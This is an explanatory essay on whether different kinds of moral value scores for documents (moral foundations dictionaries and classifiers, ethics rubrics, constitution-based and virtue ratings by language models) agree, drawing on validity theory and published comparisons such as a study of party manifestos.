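# Do moral foundations, ethics-rubric, constitution and virtue scores agree on the same documents?

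## What the four kinds of score are and what agreement would show

Value scoring means giving a document a number for the moral values it expresses, or for how well it meets some moral standard. Social scientists score speeches, news stories and social media posts to study moral and political language. AI developers score web pages to choose training text for a language model, since the model learns much of its behaviour from that text.

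Each kind of score rests on a framework, an account of what values are and which ones count. A moral foundations score is a count of words that psychologists tie to foundations such as care and loyalty. An ethics-rubric score is a rating of a document against an ethical theory, a constitution score is a rating against a written list of principles, and a virtue score is a rating of the virtues on display in the document. One way to test whether all four measure the same thing, the "value alignment" of the text, is to score the same documents in all four ways and see how far the results agree.

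### A corpus scored for safety

The choice of score affects how language models are trained in practice. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues set out to give a model its values during pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict the next word of ordinary text. They scored about 500 million documents with the SafeLM classifier, which Maini, Goyal and colleagues developed in *Safety Pretraining* (2025). The classifier uses an embedding model to convert a text into a list of numbers, then assigns one of six severity levels, from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe). Of the distinct documents, 77.4% scored 0 and 4.7% scored 3 or more, which the team treated as harmful.

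A language model then wrote a short first-person reflection for every harmful document and for a random sample of benign documents with the same total length. Together, these made up 51.4 million documents, about 10% of the corpus. The model had a constitution of 35 numbered articles in six domains, from human dignity to the concentration of power, and cited the articles relevant to the text. Each reflection appears at a random point in its document and comments only on the text before it.

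Two accounts of value already shaped this corpus. The safety score determined which documents were certain to get a reflection, and the constitution guided the content of the reflections. The two differ in scope. The constitution has articles on factual accuracy, animal welfare and democratic oversight. A calm, polite page of false medical claims, for example, could breach the article on accuracy and still score 0 for safety.

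A developer who wants to replace the safety score with a "values" score has to choose a framework, and the choice is harmless only if the frameworks agree. If they disagree, the choice changes which documents get reflections and which are left out of training, as the harmful ones were for a comparison model that Minder and colleagues trained.

Two scorers can disagree even when they rate the same property on the same scale. Minder and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose language model, re-score samples of the documents that the classifier had flagged. Of 975 documents that the classifier had rated severe, Opus confirmed 2.7% and put 61% at level 0 or 1. Typical false alarms were domain-registration records, safety data sheets and source code. Opus also gave lower scores to 85% of the sampled documents that the classifier had scored 3. The team kept the threshold anyway, because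 a false alarm only adds a reflection to a harmless page, while a missed document gets none. They re-scored only flagged documents, so the number of missed ones is unknown.

Some people score text without stating their framework. The judge prompt in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) asks for a rating from 0 to 100 of how well aligned an answer is "with human values", with no further detail. The moral-evaluation prompt in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) combines moral soundness and value alignment into a single score from 0 to 5. This vagueness is common. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) examined 50 tasks in leading journals for which researchers had prompted a language model to measure a social concept. In 29 of them, the researchers specified the concept with only a word or a short phrase. The model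 still applies a framework in such cases, but it is whatever the model absorbed in training, and nobody can inspect it.

### Four frameworks and one passage

Here is a passage that all four frameworks could score:

> The nurse reported her friend of eleven years for stealing morphine from the ward. "I betrayed her," she said. "But the patients were in pain."

Moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues developed, traces moral judgement to a small set of intuitions, usually care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The simplest instrument counts the words that a dictionary lists under each foundation. If the dictionary lists "betrayed" under loyalty and "pain" under care, a passage that uses each word once gets one hit for each foundation. The count is a presence score, which measures how much moral content of a given kind a document contains,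 whichever side the writer takes.

An ethics rubric can rate the passage against an ethical theory. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their effects on everyone's welfare, would probably approve of the nurse, since patients were suffering. A theory that gives great weight to personal obligations might rate her lower. The result is an approval score, which measures how well a document meets a standard and can be low or negative. Whoever writes the rubric must decide whether it rates the nurse's conduct or the writer's attitude to it. A rubric doesn't have to adopt a particular theory. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) instructed 13 language models to stay neutral between theories when writing grading rubrics for 500 dilemmas.

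With a constitution, the judge checks a document against a list of principles. In Minder and colleagues' constitution, whistleblowing affirms the article on accountability, the patients fall under the article on vulnerable populations, and candour between friends falls under honesty in relationships. Each article lists conduct that affirms it and conduct that violates it, so a judge could use them to give an approval score. Minder and colleagues instead told their model to cite an article whenever its theme came up, even in journalism and fiction that merely depicted a harm. A count of those citations would be much closer to a presence score, even though the articles describe approved values.

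A virtue rating describes the character the passage displays. The nurse would presumably rate high on courage and low on loyalty, so a single virtue score depends on how someone weighs the two. It also depends on whose character is rated, because the narrator of a story about a thief may be honest.

### Constructs, instruments and validity

Psychologists had the same difficulty measuring intelligence and personality, and their terms apply here. A construct is a property that a researcher wants to measure but nobody can observe directly. An instrument is a specific procedure that turns a document into a number. The SafeLM classifier is one instrument for the safety of a text. The prompt in *Follow the Gradient* (2026) is another, with its own wording for the levels from 0 to 5 and an instruction to assign the highest level that applies. A 3 from one may not mean the same as a 3 from the other.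 The scorer is the word counter, trained classifier, language model or person that applies the instrument. Two language models applying the same prompt are two scorers using one instrument, and changing either the scorer or the instrument can change the number.

Reliability is the share of variation in a score that is not random error, on a scale from 0 to 1. A word counter returns the same count every time it runs on a given document, but this consistency doesn't show whether the count measures anyone's values.

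That second matter is validity, and *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) gave the standard account of how to test it. The paper treats reliability and validity as regions on one continuum. Agreement between two ways of measuring a trait is evidence of reliability if they are very similar and of validity if they are very different. The paper requires both convergent validity, which means that different instruments for one construct give similar results, and discriminant validity, which means that instruments for different constructs give different results. It also points out that a test can fail by correlating too highly with something it should differ from.

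One of their examples comes close to virtue scoring. A 1934 study measured courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive in children, both through ratings by classmates and through a word-association test. Classmates' ratings of honesty correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of courtesy, but at only 0.12 with the word-association score for honesty. (A correlation of 1 means that two scores move together perfectly, and 0 means no such relation.) Noise explains part of the low correlation between the two honesty scores, since the word-association scores had reliabilities of only 0.28 to 0.42. But the ratings clearly had something in common that came from the classmates and not from the four traits.

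Shared method variance is correlation between two scores that comes from the way people produced them rather than from the property they wanted to measure. In ratings, its familiar form is the halo effect, where a good overall impression raises every separate mark. If one language model applies the ethics rubric, the constitution and the virtue list, a general tendency to rate a document favorably could raise all three scores together. To separate the trait from the method, Campbell and Fiske needed several traits and several methods in one table, which they called the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

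Current practice falls well short of this. In the 50 tasks that Desai and colleagues examined, researchers checked convergent validity in 39, seldom checked discriminant validity, and reported no validation in 8. In 8 tasks, researchers checked convergent validity by comparing the model's output with that of an off-the-shelf tool, such as the word-counting program LIWC, but in 6 of those nobody had verified that the tool worked on the material. Agreement with an unverified tool is weak evidence, because the tool and the model may be wrong in the same way.

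### Three correlation coefficients

Researchers usually report agreement as a correlation coefficient, a number from -1 (perfectly opposed) to 1 (perfectly matched). Three coefficients are common, and they can give different values for the same data. The scores below are invented, and a higher number means more approval in both columns.

| Document | Constitution score | Virtue score | Constitution rank | Virtue rank |
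|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: advert for a pyramid scheme | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| B: rant about a referee | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| C: bread recipe | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D: the nurse passage | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| E: food bank appeal | 10 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Pearson's r measures how closely the points lie to a straight line. For each document, take its distance from the average on each score and multiply the two distances. Add up the products, then divide by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared distances:

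r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The averages here are 4 and 3, the products add up to 13, and r = 13 / √(50 × 10) = 0.58.

Spearman's rho ignores the sizes of the scores and uses only the ranks. With d for the difference between a document's two ranks and n for the number of documents,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Four documents differ by one rank each, so Σd² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

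Kendall's tau compares how two scores order each pair of documents. Five documents make ten pairs. The two scores put eight pairs in the same order and two (A with B, and D with E) in opposite orders, so τ = (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. This means that, for two documents picked at random, the chance that the scores order them the same way is 0.6 higher than the chance that they order them oppositely.

Pearson's r is low here because of the 10 for the food bank appeal. If that score were 5, r would rise to 0.8, while rho and tau would not change. Rank correlations are therefore safer when two instruments use their scales differently, as a word count and a rating from 0 to 5 surely do. However, ties are a problem for rank correlations. The simple formulas above assume that no two documents have the same value, but more than three quarters of the documents in the corpus that Minder and colleagues scored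 have the value 0.

### What "the scores agree" can mean

Someone who reports that value scores agree may be making any of three claims. One is the ranking claim, that the scores put documents in much the same order, which a rank correlation tests directly.

The selection claim is that the scores pick out the same top (or bottom) fraction of documents. This is the claim that matters to a developer who filters or annotates a corpus, because they use the score only to decide which side of a cutoff each document falls on. Rank correlation is a poor guide to it. In the table above, rho is 0.8, but one score ranks the food bank appeal first and the other ranks the nurse passage first. A developer who kept the top fifth would therefore keep entirely different text depending on the score, while one who kept the top two fifths would keep the same text either way. Conversely, two scores can agree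 perfectly for a developer selecting 5% of a large corpus and still have a rank correlation of only about 0.14, if they flag exactly the same 5% and order everything else at random.

The single-property claim, that the scores all measure one thing, is much stronger than the other two. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. For value scores, texts would have to have a property of value alignment, and differences in that property would have to cause differences in all four scores.

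Similar rankings cannot establish that two scores measure the same property. Height and shoe size rank adults in much the same order, but they are different properties. A racist tirade scores low on nearly any measure of approval because it does harm, breaches articles on dignity and hate speech, and makes its author seem cruel. In a corpus with many tirades and many charity appeals, every pair of approval scores will correlate well, even if they disagree on every document that thoughtful people would argue about. The halo effect can produce the same pattern when one model does all the scoring. Low correlations are also ambiguous, since two noisy measures of a single property will also disagree.

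The causal definition suggests a more direct test, changing only the values in a document. For example, we could rewrite the nurse passage so that she keeps quiet about the theft and explains, "I couldn't betray her, but the patients were in pain." An ethics rubric that favours the patients and a judge given the constitution should both give the new version a lower score. A dictionary that treats "betray" and "betrayed" alike would still count one word for loyalty and one for care.

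## Moral foundations scores and how far they agree with one another

The dictionary that did not distinguish the two versions of the nurse passage is one of many instruments for scoring moral foundations. Researchers have also built weighted word lists, similarity measures, trained classifiers and prompts for language models from the same theory. Existing comparisons suggest that these instruments mostly do not rank documents alike. If they did, it would make sense to speak of "the moral foundations score" of a document and compare it with scores under other frameworks.

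### The theory and its questionnaire

Moral foundations theory describes what people moralise about, not what they should value. Haidt and his colleagues hold that the intuitions behind the foundations evolved to solve recurring problems, and that culture and experience then revise them. They trace sanctity, for example, to the need to avoid disease. Each foundation pairs a virtue with a vice: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, sanctity (or purity) and degradation. Some researchers add liberty, and others divide fairness into equality and proportionality, but most tools for scoring text keep the original five.

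Psychologists first measured the foundations in people. In the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, respondents rate from 0 to 5 how far they agree with statements such as "People should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed". Their answers describe their own views. Rehbein, Brauner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Moral reckoning* that a text, by contrast, need not express its author's beliefs, and that most researchers who score texts have ignored this.

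### Counting words

The first tool for measuring moral foundations in text was the Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD), which Jesse Graham, Haidt and Brian Nosek published in 2009. They compiled its roughly 300 words and word stems by hand to compare sermons from liberal and conservative congregations in the United States. A program counts the matches for each foundation and divides each total by the number of words in the document.

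The sentence "We will treat refugees with compassion and keep our traditions" has ten words. The MFD lists "compassion" under care and "tradition" under authority, so the sentence scores 10% for each and 0 for the other three foundations. Many researchers first delete stop words, which are very common words such as "we" and "with". That leaves five words here, and both scores double to 20%.

If we negate the sentence ("We will not treat refugees with compassion or keep our traditions"), the scores fall only to 9%, because "not" adds an eleventh word. If we delete stop words first, negation doesn't change the scores, because the standard list includes "not".

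Reported speech causes a similar problem. Rehbein and colleagues quote a conservative member of the German parliament who said that the Greens had been calling for "fair digital markets" a year earlier. The word "fair" raises the speaker's fairness score, although the speaker was describing a rival party's demand.

Neither case is a problem for a presence score, since the negated sentence does mention compassion and the speech does mention fairness. But it is a mistake to read the score as a measure of the author's own values. Separating virtue words from vice words doesn't help much, because each word is labelled as virtue or vice regardless of the writer's attitude. Rehbein and colleagues found that "fighting the causes of flight", a phrase that expresses concern for refugees, counted towards harm because of the word "fighting".

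Researchers later built two dictionaries to improve on the MFD's small vocabulary. For the MFD2.0 (2019), Jeremy Frimer and colleagues chose new seed words for each foundation and used a word embedding to find more. A word embedding gives each word a list of numbers, called a vector, so that words with similar uses have similar vectors. The team checked the candidates by hand and kept about 2,100 entries. The scoring procedure stayed the same.

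The words in the extended dictionary, or eMFD (2021), came from a crowd instead of experts. Frederic Hopp and colleagues gave news articles to online annotators, assigned each annotator a foundation, and asked them to highlight the passages that expressed it. A word's weight for a foundation is the proportion of times that annotators looking for that foundation highlighted it. "Suffer", for instance, has a weight of 0.32 for care. Each of the roughly 3,270 words has five such weights, and a document's score for a foundation is the average weight of its words that appear in the dictionary.

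The MFD score is a frequency, so adding neutral words to a text lowers the score. The eMFD score is an average over matching words only, so a document whose only listed word is "suffer" would score 0.32 for care regardless of its length.

The dictionaries' vocabularies also differ widely. In *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a version of the MFD with its stems expanded into 591 full words, and found only 281 of them in the MFD2.0. Almost 90% of the words in the eMFD were in neither of the other two dictionaries. Some entries also reflect social assumptions. The MFD2.0 lists "father" under authority and "mother" under care, so in a set of 6,800 Reddit posts about family conflicts, posts that mentioned a father scored higher on authority and those that mentioned a mother scored higher on care.

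In the same posts, Nguyen and colleagues found that the number of dictionary matches correlated with word count at 0.59 for the MFD, 0.72 for the MFD2.0 and 0.98 for the eMFD. An unadjusted eMFD count therefore mostly measures text length. The strong relation disappeared once they divided the counts by length, so comparisons between documents of different lengths need that adjustment. It doesn't solve the problem of sparse matches, though. One post of about 140 words on a sister's drug addiction registered authority because the writer used the word "refuses" once.

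### Measuring similarity in meaning

Distributed Dictionary Representation (DDR), which Justin Garten and colleagues introduced in 2018, avoids exact matches. The researcher picks a few seed words for each foundation, such as "loyal", "solidarity", "betray" and "traitor" for loyalty, and averages their vectors into one vector for the foundation, c_f. Averaging the vectors of all the words in the document gives a second vector, c_d. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

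s = (c_d · c_f) / (‖c_d‖ ‖c_f‖)

A score of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. Every document gets a score for every foundation, even if it contains no moral vocabulary. Like word counting, averaging ignores word order and is barely affected by a single "not".

Contextualized Construct Representation (CCR), from Mohammad Atari and colleagues, compares whole sentences in a text with the items of a psychological questionnaire. A language model converts both into vectors that reflect context, and the score is the cosine similarity between them. The method is attractive because psychologists have already tested the questionnaire items on people.

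An item written for one foundation may also involve another. In *MoVa*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a language model label the 30 items of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, and it assigned two foundations to four of them. One of the four was a statement that lawmakers should above all ensure fair treatment, which the model linked to both fairness and authority with near certainty. A text could be similar to that item simply because it is about government.

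### Classifiers and prompts

A third approach is to train classifiers on texts that people have labelled. MoralBERT is a set of ten such classifiers, one for each pole of each foundation, trained on posts from Twitter, Reddit and Facebook. Each classifier gives the probability that its pole is present in a text.

Mformer is a set of five classifiers that do not distinguish virtue from vice. Nguyen and colleagues trained it on 87,135 tweets, news sentences and Reddit comments, and counted a text as containing a foundation if at least one annotator said it did. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random text with the foundation above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Mformer's AUC on texts held back from training was 0.83 to 0.85, depending on the foundation. The AUC was 0.54 to 0.69 for the three dictionaries and 0.51 to 0.59 for similarity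 to seed words.

Those texts averaged 27 tokens (words or pieces of words). Mformer processes at most 510 tokens and cuts off the rest, so scoring a whole long web page requires splitting it up and deciding how to combine the parts' scores.

General-purpose language models need no special training. Chen and colleagues tested prompts for them on 16 datasets, nine of which concern moral foundations. The other seven concern Schwartz's theory of human values, Gert's common morality and Morality-as-Cooperation, which also has its own dictionary. With one prompt, the researcher asks whether a text expresses a given foundation and repeats the question for each of the five. Chen and colleagues recommend a different prompt, which lists all five foundations and has the model answer 1 or 0 for each.

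Asking GPT-4o-mini, a small and now dated model, for all the labels at once raised its F1 on Reddit comments by 0.03 to 0.25. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's positive labels that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. F1 rose from 0.21 to 0.43 for authority and from 0.14 to 0.38 for sanctity. Adding definitions, worked examples, a request for reasons or lists of dictionary words did not significantly improve the scores further.

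Chen and colleagues think that the model does better with the joint prompt because it uses one label as a clue to the others, since human annotators often assign several foundations to the same text. To test this, they asked about one foundation at a time but gave the model the labels it had predicted for the other four under the joint prompt. F1 was 0.09 to 0.29 higher than when they asked without those labels, which supports their explanation. Some of the joint prompt's gain may still come from its wording, because it names both poles of each foundation, describes the text as "morality-related", and asks what the text "involves" instead of what it "expresses".

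The joint prompt may reduce discriminant validity, even if it makes the score for each foundation more accurate. If the model's answer about loyalty depends on its answer about authority, the two scores may correlate more strongly than the content warrants.

### Six instruments on 810 manifestos

*Moral Foundation Measurements Fail to Converge on Multilingual Party Manifestos* (Stecker and Hopp, 2025) is the most direct comparison of these instruments. Hopp also led the development of the eMFD, one of the instruments compared. The study covered 810 election manifestos by 324 parties in 29 countries, written in English, Spanish, German or Dutch, with English translations used where necessary. Stecker and Hopp scored all 961,455 sentences with the MFD, MFD2.0, eMFD, DDR, CCR and MoralBERT, scoring the virtue and vice poles separately. For CCR, they used questionnaire items for the virtues and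 short descriptions of wrongdoing for the vices. They then averaged the sentence scores within each manifesto.

The Kendall correlations between instruments, averaged over all the foundations, were so low that Stecker and Hopp saw no real connection between most of them. The MFD and MFD2.0, which share vocabulary, were the clear exception. The eMFD was unrelated to either, although it also works by looking up words. DDR was mostly unrelated to the other instruments, and CCR correlated slightly with MoralBERT and the eMFD.

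They also correlated the foundations with one another inside each instrument, and the patterns were just as varied:

| Instrument | What the score is | Kendall correlations between foundations |
|---|---|---|
| MFD | Share of words on an expert list | Close to 0 |
| MFD2.0 | Share of words on a longer list | Close to 0 |
| eMFD | Average crowd weight of listed words | Mostly 0.3 to 0.5, but negative between virtues and vices |
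| DDR | Similarity to seed words | Mostly 0.6 to 0.9 |
| CCR | Similarity to questionnaire items and descriptions of wrongdoing | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| MoralBERT | Probability from a trained classifier | -0.5 to 0.5 |

Together, the two results count against DDR's validity by Campbell and Fiske's standard. If DDR validly measures care, its care score should agree more with other instruments' care scores than with its own scores for loyalty or sanctity. The reverse seems to be true. DDR's scores for different foundations nearly duplicate each other and agree little with other instruments' scores, much like the classmates' ratings of honesty and courtesy. DDR's scores presumably reflect something general about the text, such as how abstract its language is.

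Another part of the study makes it less plausible that the scores disagree because the manifestos hardly differ in moral content, which would leave mostly noise in the scores. Stecker and Hopp scored each manifesto twice, once in English translation with the English instrument and once in the original language with a translated instrument. The two sets of scores correlated at around 0.6 in most cases for CCR, and above 0.6 in most cases for DDR. (They describe DDR in their discussion as the least consistent across languages, but in their results the correlations were lowest for the MFD, from 0 to a little above 0.5.) So CCR and DDR each measure stable differences between manifestos, but not the same differences.

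Stecker and Hopp also compared the instruments' scores with the work of human coders at the Manifesto Project, which collects the manifestos. The coders mark passages about "traditional morality", and CCR's scores matched their coding by far the most closely. This counts in favour of CCR, although traditional morality covers only part of the five foundations.

They adapted a study of party ideology by Linda Bos and Sophie Minihold to see whether the choice of instrument would change a published conclusion. They tested whether a party's position on a scale from green and libertarian to traditionalist and nationalist predicts its use of each foundation. Expert ratings of the parties were available for 92 manifestos, and the regressions controlled for year and whether the party was in government.

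Ideology mostly did not predict eMFD or DDR scores, but it predicted three of the five virtues with the MFD and two with CCR. The methods disagreed most on fairness. The word-count dictionaries gave a negative relation, which on the usual coding of the scale means that traditionalist parties appeal to fairness less, while CCR gave a positive one. The sign could also change with the language. For one pole of care, the relation was positive with the translated MFD in Dutch- and German-speaking countries and negative with the original in English-speaking countries.

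Individual coefficients deserve some caution because six instruments and ten poles make up to 60 regressions, of which about three would reach significance by chance at the 5% level. Stecker and Hopp also say they cannot vouch for the models' statistical robustness. But a researcher who had used only one instrument would have seen none of this conflict. Stecker and Hopp cite a 2024 study by Kraft and Klemmensen that reached similar conclusions about political communication in English.

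The study has other limits. Manifestos are formal documents written by committees, and the results might differ for a corpus that mixes sermons, adverts and forum posts, where moral content varies much more. The averages over all foundations could hide agreement between the instruments on one or two of them. Stecker and Hopp also didn't adapt the tools to politics. Their version of DDR used word vectors trained on Wikipedia, which Garten's team had earlier found to do worse than vectors trained on news. They left out generative language models because of cost, opaque training and unstable output, so their results don't cover prompts like those in *MoVa*, which many people would now try first.

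### Dictionaries against human coders

Low agreement between instruments doesn't show which of them, if any, is right. Rehbein and colleagues compared dictionaries with human readers on a much smaller set of texts, the passages on immigration, culture and the media in six German parties' manifestos for the 2021 election. Two trained coders highlighted whatever the party presented as moral or immoral, each marking around 1,100 phrases. Four coders then assigned foundations to the phrases, and the team kept the labels that at least three chose.

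The two coders' scores correlated at 0.79 to 0.98, depending on the foundation. The team tested five dictionaries: the MFD, the MFD2.0, the eMFD, and the English and German versions of the mMPD, a dictionary for political text. The coders found no cases of sanctity, and none of the dictionaries correlated significantly with the coders on all four of the other foundations. The English mMPD did best, with significant correlations on all four except authority. The MFD and its extension, the MFD2.0, correlated significantly with each other only for fairness and loyalty.

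The examples show why the dictionary scores differed from the coders' judgments. By the team's estimate, only about a fifth of the phrases name an abstract value such as freedom or justice, and most describe an action or a goal in ordinary words. "Barrier-free accessibility" is a demand for fairness and "preserving Germany's cultural identity" is an appeal to loyalty, but neither phrase raised the dictionary score for its foundation. The Greens scored high on authority in the MFD because of sentences such as "Non-profit journalism needs legal certainty". The dictionaries also gave scores for sanctity where the coders found none, partly because a manifesto discussed sick pay for artists.

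Rehbein and colleagues don't say how many data points are behind these correlations, but their charts show one score for each party on each topic, which makes 18. The texts range from 223 to 2,368 tokens, and they are not fully independent because each party contributes three. With 18 points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.47 to be significant at the 5% level. An observed correlation of 0.4 would not be significant, yet it would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about -0.1 to 0.7. The study gives good reason to distrust the dictionaries on such material, but it can't show that their correlation with human judgement is zero.

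The figure for the human coders probably overstates their agreement as well. Their scores appear to use the same pooled foundation labels. If so, they differ only in which phrases each coder highlighted. The two coders' highlights overlapped in 75 to 80% of cases and matched exactly in fewer than half. All four coders agreed on the foundation for only about half of the phrases. Human coders still agreed with each other much more than with the dictionaries, but a correlation of 0.98 isn't a fair target for an automatic instrument.

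Some of the disagreement may also arise because the scores measure different things, rather than because one is less accurate. The coders recorded what the party itself endorsed or condemned, while a dictionary score reflects what the text mentions. This would still be a problem for the many studies that treat a dictionary score as a measure of the author's values.

Rehbein and colleagues then repeated the analysis with another way of normalising the counts. The first method divides the number of care words, for example, by the length of the document, which measures how much of the text is about care. The second divides it by the number of moral words of all kinds, which measures how much of the text's moral language is about care. Suppose that one text of 100 words has four care words and six words for other foundations, and another of the same length has two care words and no other moral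 words. The first method gives them scores of 4% and 2%, and the second gives 40% and 100%, so the ranking reverses.

With the second method, hardly any correlations were significant, either among the dictionaries or between the dictionaries and the coders. Short texts may be part of the reason, because when a text has only a few moral words, a single match can change the proportions a lot. Rehbein and colleagues note that researchers rarely explain why they chose one method over the other.

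### The case for the instruments

The developers of these instruments have also tested them. Hopp and colleagues validated the eMFD on a separate sample of news, using it to compare partisan outlets and predict which articles people would share. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, the newer dictionaries tended to do better than the original, and Mformer also worked on kinds of text that were not in its training data. On three of four such datasets, Chen and colleagues' prompt beat Mformer on every foundation, and on the fourth it was slightly worse on loyalty and sanctity. Mformer still did better than the prompt on the sources it was trained on.

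These results are compatible with the instruments' failure to converge. The developers tested each instrument against human labels, and two instruments can both predict the same labels better than chance yet hardly correlate with each other. Suppose that 30% of texts contain a foundation, that scores follow a bell curve of the same width in texts with and without it, and that the two instruments make unrelated errors. Two instruments with an AUC of 0.65, which is typical of the better dictionaries, would then correlate at roughly 0.06, and two with an AUC of 0.85, like Mformer, at roughly 0.31.

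Those figures are for single short texts. If the instruments' errors were random, averaging over many sentences would cancel most of them and the correlations would rise. The manifestos averaged nearly 1,200 sentences each, and their scores still did not agree across instruments. The errors must therefore be largely systematic, with each instrument consistently overrating some kinds of text and underrating others. For example, the word "legal" in the MFD raises the authority score of every document about regulation, whatever its length.

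Better instruments may agree more with one another, and the accuracy of Mformer and of prompted models gives some reason to expect this. But their tests mostly used texts of between eight and 110 tokens and compared the instruments with annotators' labels, so high accuracy doesn't establish that two such instruments would rank long documents alike. Two prompted models might also agree because they learned from similar data, which is a problem for other frameworks too.

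The choice of instrument can change a finding even when one instrument is clearly more accurate. Nguyen and colleagues repeated an earlier study of moral conflicts on Reddit, using Mformer instead of the MFD2.0 dictionary. In posts about family and marriage, every foundation except fairness had looked prominent with the dictionary, but only loyalty did with Mformer. Results differed for most of the study's 47 topics.

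### Which moral foundations score?

A correlation of 0.1 between a constitution score and a moral foundations score of the same documents could mean that the two frameworks emphasize different values. But the chosen moral foundations instrument might also correlate at only 0.1 with other moral foundations instruments. Unless that correlation is known too, the low score can't be attributed to a difference between the frameworks.

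A fair test should therefore include several types of moral foundations instrument, such as a dictionary, CCR and a prompted model, and report the other framework's correlation with each. The MFD and MFD2.0 would be a poor pair because they share words and a scoring procedure, so their agreement is closer to what Campbell and Fiske called reliability than to validity.

Scores from the same instrument also depend on how the researcher calculates them. Deleting stop words doubled the scores of the sentence about refugees, and using a different divisor reversed the ranking of two texts. To identify a score, a report has to name the instrument, give the divisor, and specify how the researcher handled stop words, treated virtues and vices, and combined the parts of a long document.

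Most of these instruments give each document five or ten scores, which have to be combined to get a single score. With DDR, the foundation scores rise and fall together, so their sum would differ little from any one of them. But with the MFD, the foundation scores are nearly unrelated, so two documents could get the same total, one from talk of compassion and the other from talk of obedience.

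## Ethics-rubric, constitution and virtue scores

A dictionary can detect that the nurse said "betrayed", but it can't be used to judge whether she did right. The other three kinds of score need a judge, now usually a language model, to read the document and answer a question about it. The score's designer words the question, sets the answer scale, decides what happens when the question doesn't fit the document, and chooses how to combine several answers into one number. These choices can affect a score as much as the framework does.

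### Getting a number out of a language model

The obvious method is to ask a language model for a rating. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three sets of texts that people had already compared in pairs: survey answers about immigration (for the fear they expressed), campaign adverts (for negativity) and statements in congressional hearings (for grandstanding). None of these properties is a moral framework, but the problems with this method would affect any rating scale.

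The models' ratings clustered on a few numbers. On a scale from 1 to 9, Llama-3.3-70B gave most of the adverts either a 1 or an 8. Other models' ratings clustered on different numbers, and even ratings from models in the same family often agreed only moderately. Clustering creates ties, which complicate rank correlations.

One remedy uses the probabilities behind the answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a researcher can take the average of the numbers on the scale, weighted by their probabilities, instead of the likeliest number:

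s = Σ P(k)·k / Σ P(k)

If the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to 6, 0.3 to 8, and the rest to tokens outside the scale, then s = (3.0 + 2.4) / 0.8 = 6.75. Two documents that would both have received a 6 can therefore get different scores. This helps less when a model puts nearly all its probability on one number, as the larger of two Llama models tended to do.

Another remedy is to show the judge two documents at a time and ask which has more of the property. The Bradley-Terry model then gives each document a score z, chosen so that the scores best predict the verdicts:

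P(i beats j) = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_i) + e^(z_j))

A document that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of their comparisons. A thousand documents make 499,500 pairs, but only a sample needs to be compared. In the three datasets, each text was compared about 20 to 38 times on average.

Licht and colleagues found that pairwise comparison beat plain ratings and that the weighted average did better still. Smaller models they trained on as few as 1,000 labelled pairs matched or beat the prompted ones. But pairwise scores can't show whether any document meets the standard for approval. Adding the same constant to every z leaves all the predictions unchanged, so even the top-ranked document in a corpus could be vile.

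Written anchors, which describe what each point on a scale means, did not consistently improve on a prompt with five worked examples. They are still useful because without them nobody can tell what a score of 3 means.

### Ethics rubrics

The best-known collection of moral labels sorted by theory is the ETHICS dataset, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020). It contains more than 130,000 scenarios, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk supplied the moral judgements. Its five parts pose different questions:

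| Part | What the model has to decide |
|---|---|
| Justice | Whether a reason for treating someone differently, or a claim to deserve something, is reasonable |
| Deontology | Whether an excuse releases someone from a request, or a duty follows from a role |
| Virtue ethics | Whether a given trait fits the person in the scenario |
| Utilitarianism | Which of two situations is better for the person in it |
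| Commonsense morality | Whether the narrator clearly did wrong, for example by feeding expired meat to a neighbour's dog |

The dataset has utilitarian and deontological labels, but each part has its own scenarios, so it can't show whether a utilitarian and a deontologist would rank the same texts alike.

The questions are also narrower than the theories. The utilitarian part compares only one person's well-being, although the theory counts everyone's. In the virtue part, a model that matches "cruel" to a cruel man describes him correctly without approving or disapproving of anything, so the label is closer to a presence score than to an approval score.

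Later work has mostly kept the original purpose of testing whether models can predict human moral judgements. *EALM* (2023) merged the parts into a single question-and-answer format. Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel (2023), in *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset*, found that GPT-4 did much better than earlier models, and better still when the prompt explained the setting of the judgements and included similar examples. *JETHICS* (2025) is a Japanese counterpart based on the same theories, and *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) still used the original. These results make it plausible that a current model can apply a theory to a short, clear case, but web documents are often long and unclear, and they come without a correct answer.

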